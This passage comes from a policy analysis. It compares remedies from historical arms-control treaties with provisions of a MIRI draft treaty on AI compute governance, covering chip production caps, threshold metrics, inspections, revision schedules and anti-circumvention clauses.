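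This explains part of the disagreement. Baker and colleagues studied the use of thousands of chips over several months, and their optimism does not extend to a cluster that fits in an office. The MIRI limit depends on finding such clusters. However, a secret project would need many of them, and each extra site would increase the chance that an employee or supplier reported the project.

Other critics doubt the threshold itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favours a limit on operations but expects any fixed number to go out of date soon. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that "any single point of control will be circumvented", citing smuggling and more efficient software. It still proposes compute thresholds, along with controls on who can run powerful models and rent chips.

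Better inspection does not answer this criticism. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a government could prove a model used fewer operations than the limit without proving that the limit was the right one.

### Remedies and their record

| Remedy | Historical record | Cost for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Total caps | Ended the open-ended cruiser race of three navies in 1930, but Japan later left over its share of battleships | Less computing power for civilian uses, and a dispute over shares |
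| Several metrics | SALT II's two weight limits restrained later missiles; limits on cruisers' size and guns ignored torpedoes | Low, but more ordinary machines need monitoring |
| A gap between categories | Hardly tested before war began in 1939 | Small institutions lose machines on their own premises |
| Exchanged data and inspection | Much better under START I than under the naval treaties | High, with risks to commercial and military secrets |
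| Scheduled revision | Closed some gaps, usually after someone had used them | Uncertainty for owners and repeated negotiation |
| A purpose clause | SALT II's did not settle the dispute over the SS-25 | Low on paper, but high if governments disagree about its meaning |

**Total caps.** The draft would allow an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, to limit the world's annual production of AI chips. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only this one and that of Al Ramiah and colleagues include production caps. A cap would leave fewer new chips to divert into hidden clusters, but it would not affect the 20 million already made. It would also be more expensive than a limit on cruisers, because cruisers had no civilian customers.

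**Several metrics.** Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer operations as the only trigger and would use memory speed and link speed for secondary checks, because these are complex and variable. This objection applies less to memory capacity, which is a fixed number on a specification sheet. The H20 calculation shows how much a memory capacity trigger adds. The burden is small, since a server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes and would still need no monitoring.

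**A gap between categories.** The MIRI draft creates something like the 1936 gap between cruisers and battleships. It requires owners of clusters above sixteen but below 1,000 H100-equivalents to move them into shared facilities. A university could still own its chips and use them remotely. The gap would make monitoring simpler, but it would be less effective than for ships because an evader could combine several clusters that are each small enough to fall below it.

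**Exchanged data and inspection.** The draft requires a register of covered clusters every 90 days and 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. Inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a model for the draft, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Copying that rule would cost little, though both governments might refuse it.

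The draft schedules a general review every three years. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. At the slowest rate of software progress Barnett cites, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 27 between reviews, so the emergency procedure would matter more than the scheduled review.

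*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) draws on bank regulation to argue that fixed thresholds invite strategic behaviour and that moving ones are harder to plan around. But a treaty body, unlike a national regulator, needs its members' consent to move a threshold. Lowering one is also likely to meet more resistance than raising it. American officials raised their computer thresholds in the 1990s, which gave sellers more freedom. A compute cap would have to fall as software improved, taking away equipment that people had bought lawfully. The Soviet Union resisted such a change once it had deployed the SS-19.

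**A purpose clause**, such as a ban on circumvention, is meant to cover cases where a legal metric stops serving its purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes how careless drafting or new technology can cause this. The MIRI draft's ban on splitting clusters names the forbidden conduct, so it is more useful than SALT II's general promise not to circumvent the treaty. The draft's broader ban on activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) leaves much more room for argument.

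The Executive Council would decide whether a country had broken the agreement, apparently by consensus, so either of its two founding members could block a finding against itself. The SCC had the same weakness, but the dispute over the SS-19 led only to more negotiation. The MIRI draft also allows a government with credible evidence of a dangerous violation to act alone, with sabotage or a military strike as a last resort. A dispute over an undefined word could therefore be much more dangerous than it was under SALT I.
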